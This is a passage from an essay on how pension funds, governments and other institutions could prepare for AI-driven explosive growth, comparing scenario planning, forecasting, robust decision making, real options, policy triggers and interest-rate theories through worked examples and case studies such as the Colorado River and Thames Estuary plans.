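However, experts who had worked with a single scenario tended to become more favourable to investments that suited it, so a board that reads one gripping account of an AI boom may plan only for that boom. The experts who were most certain at the start changed only about 36% of their judgements, while the rest changed 70% or more. Part of this gap may come from the scale, since experts who started at the top of it could not become more confident.

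Other studies are just as mixed. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, scenario analysis helped players of a business game give up a strategy that had stopped working, though the effect depended on how well they had done before. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility* reports no significant change in how participants perceived their organisation's agility. Scenario work probably makes some people more willing to keep their options open, but nobody has shown that it makes institutions perform better.

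### Attaching forecasts to the stories

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Scoblic and Tetlock point out that people may think a war with China over a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause. A board could make the same mistake with the concentrated boom. Suppose explosive growth has a 4% chance, wages fall in half of those futures, and real interest rates fall in half of the futures where wages fall. The concentrated boom, which combines all three, then has a 1% chance, but it may feel much more likely to a board that has just spent a day imagining it.

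Scoblic and Tetlock would keep the scenarios and attach clusters of short-term forecasting questions to them. Each question must be precise enough for a clairvoyant to answer without asking what it means. "Will AI transform the economy?" is too vague, but "Will official figures put labour's share of US income below 52% in 2028?" comes much closer.

The best questions have different answers in different scenarios. Heavy spending on data centres is a poor way to distinguish them, because it fits both booms and, until the crash, the no-boom case. A rise in long-term real interest rates to 4% would point towards the shared boom, and a sharp fall in labour's share of income would point towards the concentrated one. Asking several kinds of question makes planners less likely to read too much into any one answer.

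To see how useful an answer is, suppose a board gives the concentrated boom a 1% chance. It thinks labour's share has a 60% chance of falling below 52% by 2028 if that boom is coming, and a 5% chance otherwise. If the share does fall that far, the chance of the boom rises to 11%, and the board can justify spending about eleven times as much to prepare for it. If not, the chance drops to 0.4%. The board also gets some warning before 2028, because forecasters will revise their estimates as the evidence changes.

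The approach works best over short periods. Scoblic and Tetlock say that the top forecasters in a US government tournament scored 30% better than CIA analysts who had classified information. But on events three to five years away, even the best forecasters do little better than chance. In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, growth takes about three years to rise from 15% to 30%, so reliable forecasts of explosive growth might come only when it was already close. Scoblic and Tetlock report no trial of using scenarios and forecasts together.

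Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, and the forecasting platform Metaculus have since turned the idea into a procedure. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman break each scenario into its causes and the signs that would reveal them, then write forecasting questions about those signs. They favour questions whose answers would most help a decision, revise the scenarios as forecasts change, and time their briefings to the institution's planning cycle. That timing might have helped at Shell, where most decision centres heard the warning in 1972 and carried on as before.

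Forecasting questions cover only the futures someone has thought to write down, whereas robust decision making uses a computer to search for conditions in which a plan would fail.

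## The case for robust decision making

Planners usually start with expert estimates of how likely each future is and pick a plan to suit those estimates. But if one pension trustee puts the chance of explosive growth at 1% and another puts it at 30%, they may never get as far as choosing a plan. Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the conditions under which it would fail, so the two trustees may be able to agree on a plan even if they still disagree about the odds.

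In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed robust decision making at RAND for decisions whose effects last for decades. Lempert still defends it in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), arguing that pursuing better predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, for problems as complex as climate change.

### How the method works

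The planners first list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they cannot control and the measures by which people will judge the result. They also need a computer model that connects all three. For a pension fund, the actions might include buying AI shares or long-term bonds. The uncertainties would include wages, interest rates and share prices, and the main measure would be whether the fund can pay its pensions.

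The computer then runs each strategy through thousands of combinations of assumptions. Five uncertainties with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations, though a well-spread sample of a few thousand is often enough. The planners use software to find what the failures have in common. For example, a hypothetical fund might fail in most futures where real interest rates fall below 0.5% and wages drop by more than 15%, however fast the economy grows. Its trustees would learn to watch wages and interest rates more closely than growth. They would then revise the strategy and run everything again.

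Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this on global economic development and pollution. One of their strategies held pollution per dollar of output constant after 2010, and at first it looked robust. A computer search then found a future in which cutting pollution cost poor countries about ten times as much as it had in the past, and the target wrecked their economies. So the researchers changed the strategy to relax the target if the annual cost passed 1% of GDP.

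The capped strategy did much better, but it still did much worse than the best alternative in 51 of 2,278 sampled futures. In its worst case, pollution grew unchecked and caused waves of epidemics. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that this was only a demonstration, because their model was too crude to guide real policy and RAND experts stood in for the people the policy would affect.

### Three rules for choosing

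The method relies heavily on regret, or how far a strategy falls short of the best one available. The regret of strategy *j* in future *f* is

*R*(*j*, *f*) = max*ₖ* *P*(*k*, *f*) − *P*(*j*, *f*),

where *P* is performance and *k* runs through all the available strategies. Lempert and colleagues calculate it separately for each measure of success, since people disagree about what counts as success.

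Suppose a pension fund is choosing between its current portfolio and two that hold more AI shares. All the scores in the table are invented. A score of 100 means the fund keeps every promise, and a score below 80 counts as failure. The expected scores assume a 5% chance of the shared boom, a 5% chance of the concentrated boom and a 90% chance of no boom.

| Portfolio | Shared boom | Concentrated boom | No boom | Expected score | Largest regret |
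|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 110 | 70 | 95 | 94.5 | 50 |
| Large AI tilt | 140 | 120 | 60 | 67 | 35 |
| Modest AI tilt | 120 | 90 | 85 | 87 | 30 |

A board that wants the highest expected score keeps the current portfolio, because that portfolio does best in the no-boom case, which is by far the most likely.

A board that wants to minimize its maximum regret, following a rule associated with the statistician L. J. Savage, chooses the modest tilt, which is never more than 30 points behind the best choice. The current portfolio's largest regret is 50 points, in the concentrated boom, where it scores 70 and the large tilt scores 120. The large tilt's largest regret is 35 points, in the no boom case, where it trails the current portfolio.

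A board that insists on a minimum of 80 in every case also chooses the modest tilt, because the other two portfolios each score below 80 in one case. A stricter version of this rule picks the portfolio with the highest worst score. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, warns that this is often too conservative. For example, a portfolio that scored 86 in every case would win under the stricter rule because it would beat the modest tilt by one point in the no boom case, even though it would score 34 points lower in the shared boom.

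To choose between the current portfolio and the modest tilt, the trustees need to agree on how much they mind failure, but not on the precise odds of a boom. If the two booms are equally likely and the total chance of a boom is *p*, the current portfolio's expected score is 95 − 5*p* and the modest tilt's is 85 + 20*p*. The modest tilt scores higher only if *p* is above 40%. The trustees who disagreed about whether the chance was 1% or 30% would therefore both keep the current portfolio if they went by expected score, and both choose the modest tilt if they insisted on a minimum score of 80.

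The modest tilt has the highest expected score only between 40% and 50%, since the large tilt scores higher above 50%. Almost the only reason to choose the modest tilt is to avoid failure.

### The Colorado River study

One of the largest applications of the method concerned the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. Seven US states and Mexico have rights to 16.5 million acre-feet of its water a year, enough to cover 16.5 million acres to a depth of one foot. The river may carry much less than that in future, and nobody knows how much less.

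For the *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012), the federal Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states in the river's basin simulated the river month by month to 2060 in 23,508 futures. These combined different river flows, demands for water and rules for operating the reservoirs. The flows came from historical records, reconstructions of the more distant past and climate models.

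One kind of failure was the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, falling below 1,000 feet above sea level. Without new action, this happened in 19% of the simulated years between 2041 and 2060. From thousands of simulations, the analysts found that failures mostly came in futures that met two conditions, both of which a water manager can measure: the Colorado River averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term, and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought.

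They then tested four packages of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. The simulated managers added measures only when the lakes or the river fell below set levels. This reduced Lake Mead's failures to between 3% and 6% of years. By 2060, the packages cost roughly $2 billion to $5 billion a year, and up to $7 billion under the climate-model flows. The package with the most measures cost the most, and the one with the fewest cost the least but left Lake Mead failing most often.

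The study also helped sort measures by urgency. Under every package, urban water conservation was needed soon in most futures. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, also list farm conservation and groundwater desalination as consistently effective. By contrast, a seawater desalination plant in California was necessary in only about 15% of futures under one of the packages, so planners could wait for signs of severe drought before building it. An institution preparing for explosive growth would benefit from sorting its measures the same way, since it could act now on whatever helps in most futures and put off the expensive measures.

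These results describe a model of the river, and the real river may behave differently. No package removed every failure. The Bureau of Reclamation cautions that the share of simulated years with a failure is not a probability. The 19% depends on which futures the analysts included, and more dry ones would have raised it.

The agency still uses this approach. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the agency judges new operating plans by how wide a range of flows they can handle and by the conditions in which they are likely to fail. According to RiverWare (2026), whose software simulates the river, the final analysis tested each plan against 400 sequences of flows.

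But the seven states still could not agree, and in August 2026 the federal government set a ten-year framework for managing the river, with operating rules for 2027 and 2028, without a deal among them (Winslow 2026, *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal*). Simulations can show which plans would fail in a drought, but not which state should give up water. A government preparing for the concentrated boom would face a similar dispute over who should pay.

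### Using it for AI

Nobody appears to have published a full robust decision making analysis of explosive growth, or of AI policy more broadly, but some writers have recommended the approach or something close to it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats AI regulation as a problem of deep uncertainty. It recommends that policymakers have the means to act early and expand their efforts, respond quickly as conditions change, and set risk thresholds suited to complex systems. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a LessWrong post, proposes generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that would do well in almost all of them. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of national AI strategy.

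The main obstacle to using robust decision making here is probably the lack of a well-tested economic model. Engineers understand well how water moves through a river system, and they have about a century of flow records to check their simulations against. Economists have no comparable record of what happens when machines can do most work. Reasonable assumptions can lead to very different results, as the two models that Korinek co-wrote show.

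Lempert and colleagues suggest handling such disagreements by testing the same strategies in several models. A pension fund could use one model in which weak links hold growth down, one in which automated research makes growth explode, and one in which weak consumer demand limits growth. If its portfolio failed in all three whenever wages fell sharply, the trustees would know they needed to address that vulnerability without having to decide which model was right.

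A smaller exercise would still be worthwhile. A fund's actuaries already have models of its assets and obligations, and they could run these on thousands of combinations of wages, interest rates and AI share prices without modelling AI. They would find out which combinations the fund could not survive, though not how likely those combinations were.

### Which futures to include

The results depend on which futures planners include, so a strategy can look robust because nobody tested it against a future in which it would fail. In the portfolio example, a board that left out the concentrated boom would see no failure in its current portfolio.

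This is disputed on the Colorado River. Some experts and water managers told Aspen Journalism (*Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough*, 2026) that the flow estimates in the January 2026 draft did not allow for the scarcity that climate change would bring. If they are right, even a plan that passed most of the tests could fail.

Lempert and colleagues reply that planners should err on the side of including futures that may turn out to be implausible, because people can examine and reject such a future if it proves decisive, but can't examine one that nobody included. Out of thousands of futures, the trustees would have to review and argue about only the few that could change their decision.

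The reply works well when people disagree about numbers, such as how far wages might fall, but less well when the model leaves out a mechanism. If a model assumes that faster growth always raises interest rates, searching its scenarios won't reveal the concentrated boom, in which rates fall. Lempert and colleagues partly dealt with this by asking RAND experts for surprises that might defeat their capped strategy. The experts suggested a sudden technological advance, a global epidemic and a future generation that cared nothing for today's values. The strategy performed fairly well, but the researchers admit that with more time or a richer model the experts could have found surprises that cast doubt on it.

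### When one far-fetched case decides

The rule of smallest maximum regret works badly when planners include every conceivable future. Suppose the board adds a fourth case to the portfolio example, in which a handful of AI firms come to own almost everything. In this case, the current portfolio scores 20, the modest tilt 50 and the large tilt 120. The modest tilt's largest regret rises from 30 to 70, while the large tilt's stays at 35, so under the rule the board would now choose the large tilt. It would be choosing a portfolio that fails in the no boom case, which has about a 90% chance, because of a case that might have a one-in-a-million chance.

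The rule that requires a score of at least 80 in every case does no better. None of the three portfolios passes once the fourth case is included, so the rule leaves the board with no portfolio to choose.

Adding an option that no sensible trustee would choose can also change which option wins. Suppose we set aside the fourth case and a consultant adds an all-AI portfolio that scores 140 in the shared boom, 130 in the concentrated boom and zero if there is no boom. The best score in the concentrated boom rises from 120 to 130. This raises the modest tilt's largest regret to 40, so the large tilt wins again with 35. Ranking options by expected score avoids this problem, because adding an option does not change the expected scores of the others.

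Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters and that people can manipulate it by lying about how much weight they give to each future. Their own method applies the rule loosely. They look for strategies with small regret across a wide range of futures, and then describe the futures in which the chosen strategy would do badly.

One way to do this is to count the futures in which a strategy's regret stays within some limit. With the fourth case included and a limit of 30 points, the modest tilt and the large tilt each pass in three of the four cases. The tie is easy to break, because the modest tilt fails in a far-fetched case and the large tilt fails in the most likely one, but breaking it this way requires a judgement about probability. *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes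 a defence of the approach that accepts the need for such judgements and agrees that planning around wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive.

### What it costs to ignore the odds

At the 5%, 5% and 90% odds, the modest tilt's expected score is 7.5 points lower than the current portfolio's. A board that chose the tilt without considering the odds might be giving up a lot for protection it would probably never use.

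Defenders answer that their method brings in probabilities at the end, when fewer of them matter. Lempert and colleagues calculated how likely the 51 bad futures would have to be before policymakers should abandon the capped strategy. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, giving the 51 a combined probability of about 19%, although they made up 2% of the sample. People who disagreed about whether that probability was 1% or 10% could still agree to keep the strategy.

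That threshold also depends on which futures the analysis includes. When the researchers allowed for sudden technological advances, each bad future had to be only five times as likely as the others, and the required combined probability fell to about 12%.

The Bureau of Reclamation adds that planners who rely on assumed odds may make needlessly expensive or austere decisions if the future turns out better than they assumed.

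This is a good reason to test a range of odds, but it does not justify ignoring them. For the pension fund, the break-even chance of a boom is 40%, or 33% if the concentrated boom is the only kind possible. Both figures are far above the chances that the surveyed economists and AI experts gave to growth above 10%, even if AI progress was rapid. At the even odds that Erdil and Besiroglu gave for explosive growth this century, the modest and large tilts would both have an expected score of 95, compared with 92.5 for the current portfolio. Expected scores alone would justify a change only if the board's view were much closer to theirs than to the economists'.

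The board could still prefer the modest tilt if it considered failure much worse than the scores imply. At the 5%, 5% and 90% odds, each point below 80 would have to matter as much as 16 ordinary points. Lower wages alone would not justify that weight. On the usual assumption about income, a 25% pay cut makes an extra dollar worth only a third more. The board would need a stronger reason, such as a shortfall that would force the fund to close.

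It might be better to look for a plan that gives up less expected score, which is the purpose of revising strategies and testing them again. Suppose the fund could keep its current portfolio and add a hedge that raised its score in the concentrated boom from 70 to 80 but lowered it by two points in each of the other two cases. The fund would then meet the minimum of 80 in all three cases, and its expected score would be 93.1, only 1.4 points below the current portfolio's. To justify the hedge, each point below 80 would have to matter only about four times as much as a point above it, which is much easier to defend.

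The hedge would still have a larger maximum regret than the modest tilt, at 40 points against 30, so a board that strictly minimized maximum regret would reject it. At these odds, the board would probably be wiser to set a minimum the fund must not fall below and look for the cheapest way to stay above it. If no one sells a suitable hedge, the fund might get some of the same protection by arranging now to change its portfolio when wages or interest rates start to move.

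## The case for small early commitments that can be expanded

A real option is the ability to take or expand an action later, when more is known, in return for a small commitment now. A shopkeeper who may need more room in five years could pay the neighbour a fee today for the right to buy the premises next door at a fixed price. The shopkeeper buys if trade is good and otherwise loses only the fee. A pension fund does something similar when it arranges now to change its portfolio once wages start to fall.

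### Why flexibility has value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Development is irreversible, but preserving the area for now leaves both choices open. A government that expects to learn more should therefore be slower to develop than one that ignores what it might learn. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment applied the idea to companies.

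Suppose a dam would be worth $100 million, and the valley it floods will turn out to be worth either $40 million or $140 million, with equal odds. Building now gains $10 million on average. If the government will know the valley's value in a year, it can wait and build only if the value is low. That gains $60 million half the time, or $30 million on average. Even if the delay costs $5 million, waiting gains $25 million on average, $15 million more than building now.

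*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes two ways economists measure this advantage. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's measure is the value of learning if the government waits. Here it is $20 million, because a government that waited and learned nothing would gain only $5 million. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net value of waiting, the $15 million. The $5 million difference between the two measures is the cost of the delay.

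According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the argument for waiting requires that the decision is irreversible, its consequences are uncertain, and there is a chance to learn more. The government would gain nothing by waiting if it could restore the valley for free or would never find out the valley's value.

A small first step limits two kinds of irreversible loss. A government cannot recover the money it spent on a large programme that nobody needed, and it cannot undo a year in which millions of people lost their wages and got no help. Irreversibility is usually a reason to spend less now, but with explosive growth it can also be a reason to act early.

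### A dormant payment system

Suppose a government could build a system for sending money to people who lose their income to AI, and leave it switched off until needed. It could instead launch a full programme of retraining and income support straight away. The figures below are invented, in billions of dollars, and assume a 5% chance of a boom that causes such income losses.

| Plan | Cost now | Loss if the boom comes | Expected total cost |
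|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Dormant payment system | 1 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Full programme | 10 | 5 | 10.25 |

The dormant system costs 1 and prevents a loss of 30 in the boom, so its expected benefit is 1.5. It pays for itself if the chance of the boom is above 3.3%. The full programme costs 9 more and adds only 0.25 to the expected benefit. Even if the boom were certain, the dormant system would be the better choice, because the extra 9 would prevent only another 5 of losses. But a finance minister who compared the full programme only with doing nothing would reject it at any chance below 29%, and might wrongly conclude that no preparation was worth the money.

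The dormant system helps only if the government switches it on in time. If it does so with probability *q*, and the chance of the boom is *p*, the system's expected net benefit is

30*pq* − 1.

If the boom has a 5% chance of happening, *q* has to exceed two thirds. A government that usually argues for a year before acting might not reach that threshold.

False alarms matter too, so a more sensitive trigger is not always better. At these odds, no boom is 19 times as likely as a boom. If switching the system on by mistake wasted $5 billion, even a system that never failed in a boom would stop paying for itself once the chance of a false alarm passed about 11%.

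Upkeep could also use up the $500 million by which the system's expected benefit exceeds its building cost. Over twenty years, that sum would cover only $25 million a year for staff and software. On the other hand, the government could use the same system in a recession or a pandemic. If that use were worth $500 million over the system's life, a 1.7% chance of a boom would be enough to justify building it. At a 1% chance, close to what the surveyed economists gave to growth above 10%, the system's use in ordinary emergencies would have to be worth $700 million for it to break even.

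### The Thames Estuary plan

The best-known plan built on this reasoning is Thames Estuary 2100, which protects London from tidal flooding. Its largest decision concerns the Thames Barrier, which opened in 1984 and is a row of movable gates across the river. The planners originally estimated that upgrading or replacing it would cost £1.6 billion to £5.3 billion. Nobody knew how far the sea would rise, so they spent six years and about £16 million working out how to postpone the expensive choices safely.

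*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) describes the method. The planners choose measurable indicators, such as sea level or how often the Barrier closes. For each one, they set a threshold at which London will need new protection and estimate how long that protection will take to plan and build (the lead time). They then forecast when the indicator will reach the threshold, count back by the lead time to find the decision point, and move that date earlier to allow for uncertainty.

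For example, the planners assumed that the Barrier would become unreliable if it had to close more than 70 times a year. Suppose it closes 40 times a year now, the number rises by two each year, and raising the river walls takes ten years. The Barrier would reach its limit in fifteen years, so London would have five years to decide whether to raise the walls. If closures rose by three a year instead, London would have to decide immediately.

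The plan also includes real options in the strict sense. Ramsbottom and Reeder recommend reserving land for future defences, giving new walls foundations strong enough to carry higher ones, and in some cases starting design work early to shorten the lead time. The planners' central case had extreme water levels rising by 90 centimetres by 2100, and their revised worst case was 2.7 metres. The difference affected which large project looked best for late in the century, but in both cases the first step was to maintain and improve the existing defences.

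According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the first phase, up to 2035, covers maintenance and planning. The agency and its partners will raise defences from 2035 to 2050. They must decide what to do about the Barrier by 2040 and have the chosen solution working by 2070. The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten.

*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the large changes made in the plan's first full update, in 2023. The agency moved the Barrier decision from 2050 to 2040, and the deadline for improving the defences upstream of it from 2065 to 2050. It also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream upgrades from five years to 10–15 years. The agency found these errors through its reviews while there was still time to act, which is good evidence for the method. But the planners had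 badly underestimated how long a familiar kind of engineering would take to plan, and a government building a new kind of payment system could easily do the same.

The sea also rises slowly enough for reviews every five years, but economic growth could change much more quickly. Jones and Tonetti's approximation for their fast case implies that a government wanting a measure ready when growth reached 30% would have to decide when growth was only about 12% if the measure took five years to prepare, and at about 7% if it took ten.

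### What could trigger a response to AI

A good trigger moves before the damage and seldom moves without a boom. It's hard to find one that does both.

The automation of AI research would probably advance first. METR studied this inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. AI was mostly assisting researchers and could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

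This indicator could give years of warning, but it could also rise without much effect on wages, because bottlenecks elsewhere might hold the economy back. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report, adds that more automation may be needed just to keep AI improving at its current pace. AI companies also own most of the useful data. Anthropic published some of its data in *When AI builds itself*, but a government would be unwise to base a law on figures that companies can stop releasing.

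AI investment would also rise before the damage. But spending by the five firms that Wachter and Wachter studied more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, so a trigger set at a doubling would already have gone off. Because a surge in investment can also precede a crash, it is a poor reason to start paying people, though perhaps a reasonable one to update a plan.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, would probably rise too late to be a good trigger for expanding commitments. Firms raise it partly by producing the same amount with fewer workers, so some workers would already have lost their jobs by the time it rose. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI and is hard to interpret in real time. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the quarterly increase at an annual rate, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity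 up 2.1 percent* gives the increase over the whole year. A 3% trigger would have been met by one official figure but not the other.

Early estimates of productivity growth for 2025 also differed. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson put it at about 2.7%, nearly double the average over the past decade, and told Fortune (2026) that earlier spending on AI was starting to pay off. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, in The Nightly, reported an estimate of 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. The same article cites Jason Furman's estimate that spending on data centres and related capital produced about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025, so even a jump in GDP might reflect only that spending.

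Labour's share of income would fall as workers were displaced, so it would confirm the displacement but give little warning. It is still a better trigger for income support than productivity, because it would distinguish a boom with concentrated gains from one in which most workers did well. Employment and total wages, which payroll-tax records can show every month, would signal the change faster. They would also fall in an ordinary recession, but that may be acceptable if the response is to help people who have lost their income.

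In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether advances in computing were about to make growth accelerate sharply. In a 2017 version, he defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year and applied six tests to US data. Two were weakly positive, because capital's share of income was rising and information technology made up a growing share of the capital stock. The other four were negative or ambiguous; productivity growth, for example, was not speeding up. Extending the two positive trends put the singularity about a century or more away.

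Extending a steady trend is a poor way to predict when growth will accelerate, and institutions that relied on these tests to trigger action would also act too late. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. By then, labour's share would have fallen from about 60% to 20%. Wages still rise rapidly in the simulation, but in the concentrated boom scenario, a government that waited for that signal would have left people without help for years.

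The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds other measures, including interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026, it rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found no decisive evidence overall. Two or three of the twelve would normally rate as mild or strong under its cut-offs even if nothing had changed since 2010. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continued trends that began well before the current AI boom. The tracker deliberately omits leading indicators, so it is better suited to confirming a boom than to warning of one.

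A government could use different indicators to trigger different steps. If research automation sped up, it could test the payment system and hire staff, which would cost little if the alarm proved false. It could then start the payments if employment and wages fell. The RAND report supports part of this approach, arguing that labour policies can respond to observed economic effects if governments build the necessary systems beforehand.

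But the RAND report also warns against automatic "trip wires". AI has passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable without any major policy change, and people argue about what each one means. This is a strong objection to tying policy to an AI test score, but a weaker one to automatic payments for people who have lost their wages. The right response to lost wages depends much less on how anyone interprets the technology. Payments that started automatically, and that lawmakers could vote to stop, would probably raise *q* more than payments that needed a vote to begin. The threshold would still have to be low enough to start them early, unlike that of the World Bank's pandemic bonds, which paid out only after Covid-19 had spread around the world.

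### If growth outruns the trigger

Explosive growth might arrive too quickly for any of this to work. The RAND report describes how AI systems could speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or weeks inside the laboratories. Economic statistics would not show this progress at first. Once companies released the new systems, jobs might disappear faster than a government could pass a law.

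The usual reply is to take the slow steps first. Suppose the warning before a boom is equally likely to be any length from zero to six years. A government that started from scratch and needed four years to set up payments would have a one-in-three chance of being ready in time. If it had already passed the law and built a register of whom to pay, and needed only one more year, its chance would be five in six. The dormant system needs a chance above two in three, so the remaining work would have to take less than two years.

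Institutions should order preparations by how long they take as well as by how much they matter. A government can set the size of a payment in an afternoon, so that decision can wait, but it should start early on the legal power to pay, a reliable register, and room in its budget, because these take time to create. An insurer might begin with the terms of the thirty-year policies it has yet to sell.

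The reply does not help if a boom is only a year or two away. The RAND report acknowledges that on the shortest timelines many preparations would not be ready, and recommends prioritising actions that institutions can carry out quickly. A government that doesn't know how long it has should probably start the slow legal work now while making whatever quick improvements it can to its existing payment systems. If a boom came without warning, only protection already in force would help, but at a 5% chance the full programme is too expensive to justify on that ground.

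Market prices change every day, so they might give faster warning than official statistics. But a fund that waited for them to move would pay more for the shares and options it wanted. The direction of the signal is also uncertain. The Stanford tracker counts a rise in real interest rates as evidence of a transformation, whereas in the concentrated boom real rates would fall. The tracker raised that indicator from neutral to mild between the lab's June version and July 2026.

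## Whether interest rates would rise or fall

Long-term bonds would lose heavily in the shared boom, where real interest rates rise, and gain in the concentrated boom, where real rates fall. An institution preparing for explosive growth therefore needs a view on which way rates will move before it buys or sells these bonds. A pension fund may fear falling rates, which make pensions more expensive to fund, while a finance ministry may fear rising rates, which make public debt more expensive to refinance.

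Economists disagree even about the direction, and much of the disagreement is about whose income would grow.

### The standard prediction

Suppose someone is deciding whether to spend a dollar today or lend it for a year. In the standard theory, the real interest rate that makes the two choices equally attractive is roughly

*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *γg* − ½*γ*²*v*.

The first term, *ρ*, is impatience. People who value next year's spending 1% less just because it comes later need 1% interest to wait. The term *m* is the yearly chance of human extinction. A 1% chance that nobody will be around to spend the money adds another percentage point to the rate.

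The lender's expected growth in consumption is *g*, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. A dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much if *γ* is 1, and a quarter as much if *γ* is 2. People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save, so they ask for more interest to lend.

The last term covers uncertainty, where *v* is the variance of growth. A dollar helps people more if they turn out poor than rich, so uncertain people save more and accept a lower rate. In this version of the theory, *γ* also measures their aversion to risk. If *γ* is 2, uncertainty lowers the rate by only 0.08 percentage points when growth typically differs from its forecast by 2 points, but by 8 points when it typically differs by 20.

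In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this theory to argue that rapid growth and extinction risk from AI would both raise real rates, because both make future money less useful to the lender. With impatience of 1% and *γ* at 1, the real rate is 2% if growth per person is 1%, and 31% if growth per person is 30%.

The 31% rate applies only while the boom lasts. If growth ran at 30% for five years and 1% for the next twenty-five, the same formula would give a thirty-year rate of about 6.4%, close to the 7% in the shared boom.

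Fear of extinction should push interest rates up, because people have less reason to save if nobody will be left to use the savings. Fear of a depression has the opposite effect, since people expect to be alive but poor and so value savings more. Chow and colleagues have no direct evidence on extinction and rates, but they cite a study from Malawi in which people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

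### How closely rates have followed growth

Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real interest rates with professional forecasters' ten-year growth forecasts, using survey data from 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. If the same relationship held for a 28-point jump in expected growth, real rates would rise by about 15 points.

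That is a very long extrapolation. Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so their data include nothing like the start of an explosion. Changes in growth forecasts also explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in rate changes. The results support the standard prediction about which way rates move in ordinary times, but they are little help in estimating how far rates would move in a boom.

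Chow and colleagues also say that rates might not rise if people mostly care about being richer than their neighbours, since growth that lifts everyone would leave them just as keen on extra money. The same is true if AI keeps producing new things worth buying. Someone who could buy an extra decade of healthy life in 2050 would have a good reason to save for it, however rich they expected to be. A sensible reply in *AGI Cannot Be Predicted from Real Interest Rates*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that this objection weakens the inference from rates to beliefs, but low rates are still evidence that most investors do not expect such AI soon.

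A small chance of explosive growth would have little effect on bond yields. If investors saw a 5% chance of a boom so large that extra money would be worthless to them in thirty years, the price of a thirty-year bond would fall by 5% and its yield would rise by only 0.17 percentage points. Ordinary news moves yields by more than that, so a pension trustee cannot rule out a 5% chance of explosive growth by looking at them.

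### When the people buying bonds are not getting rich

Caleb Maresca of New York University gets the opposite result in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In Maresca's main calculation, AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, which is the extra return investors get for holding shares instead of safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

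This is because the *g* in the formula is the consumption growth of whoever buys the bonds, and their consumption may shrink while the economy grows. According to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, the people who push rates down in Maresca's model are workers who live on their wages and cannot invest in risky markets. They expect AI to make their labour less valuable, so they save as much as they can in the only asset open to them. With impatience of 1% and *γ* at 1, someone who expects their consumption to fall by 1% a year would lend at a rate of zero.

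A chance of becoming poorer can also move interest rates more than an equal chance of becoming richer. Suppose *γ* is 4 and a saver sees a 5% chance of being a quarter poorer in thirty years. This lowers the yield they will accept on a thirty-year bond by about 0.34 percentage points, twice as much as a 5% chance of unlimited wealth would raise it.

Maresca's result depends on workers and shareholders being separate groups. If shareholders could borrow at near zero and comfortably earn 20% on the money, their borrowing would push the safe rate back up. Shares must therefore be risky enough, or borrowing difficult enough, to stop them. Many workers also own shares through their pension funds, so the groups are less separate than the model requires. But a worker with a small pension whose wages are threatened would still lose overall, so the mechanism could still work, though more weakly.

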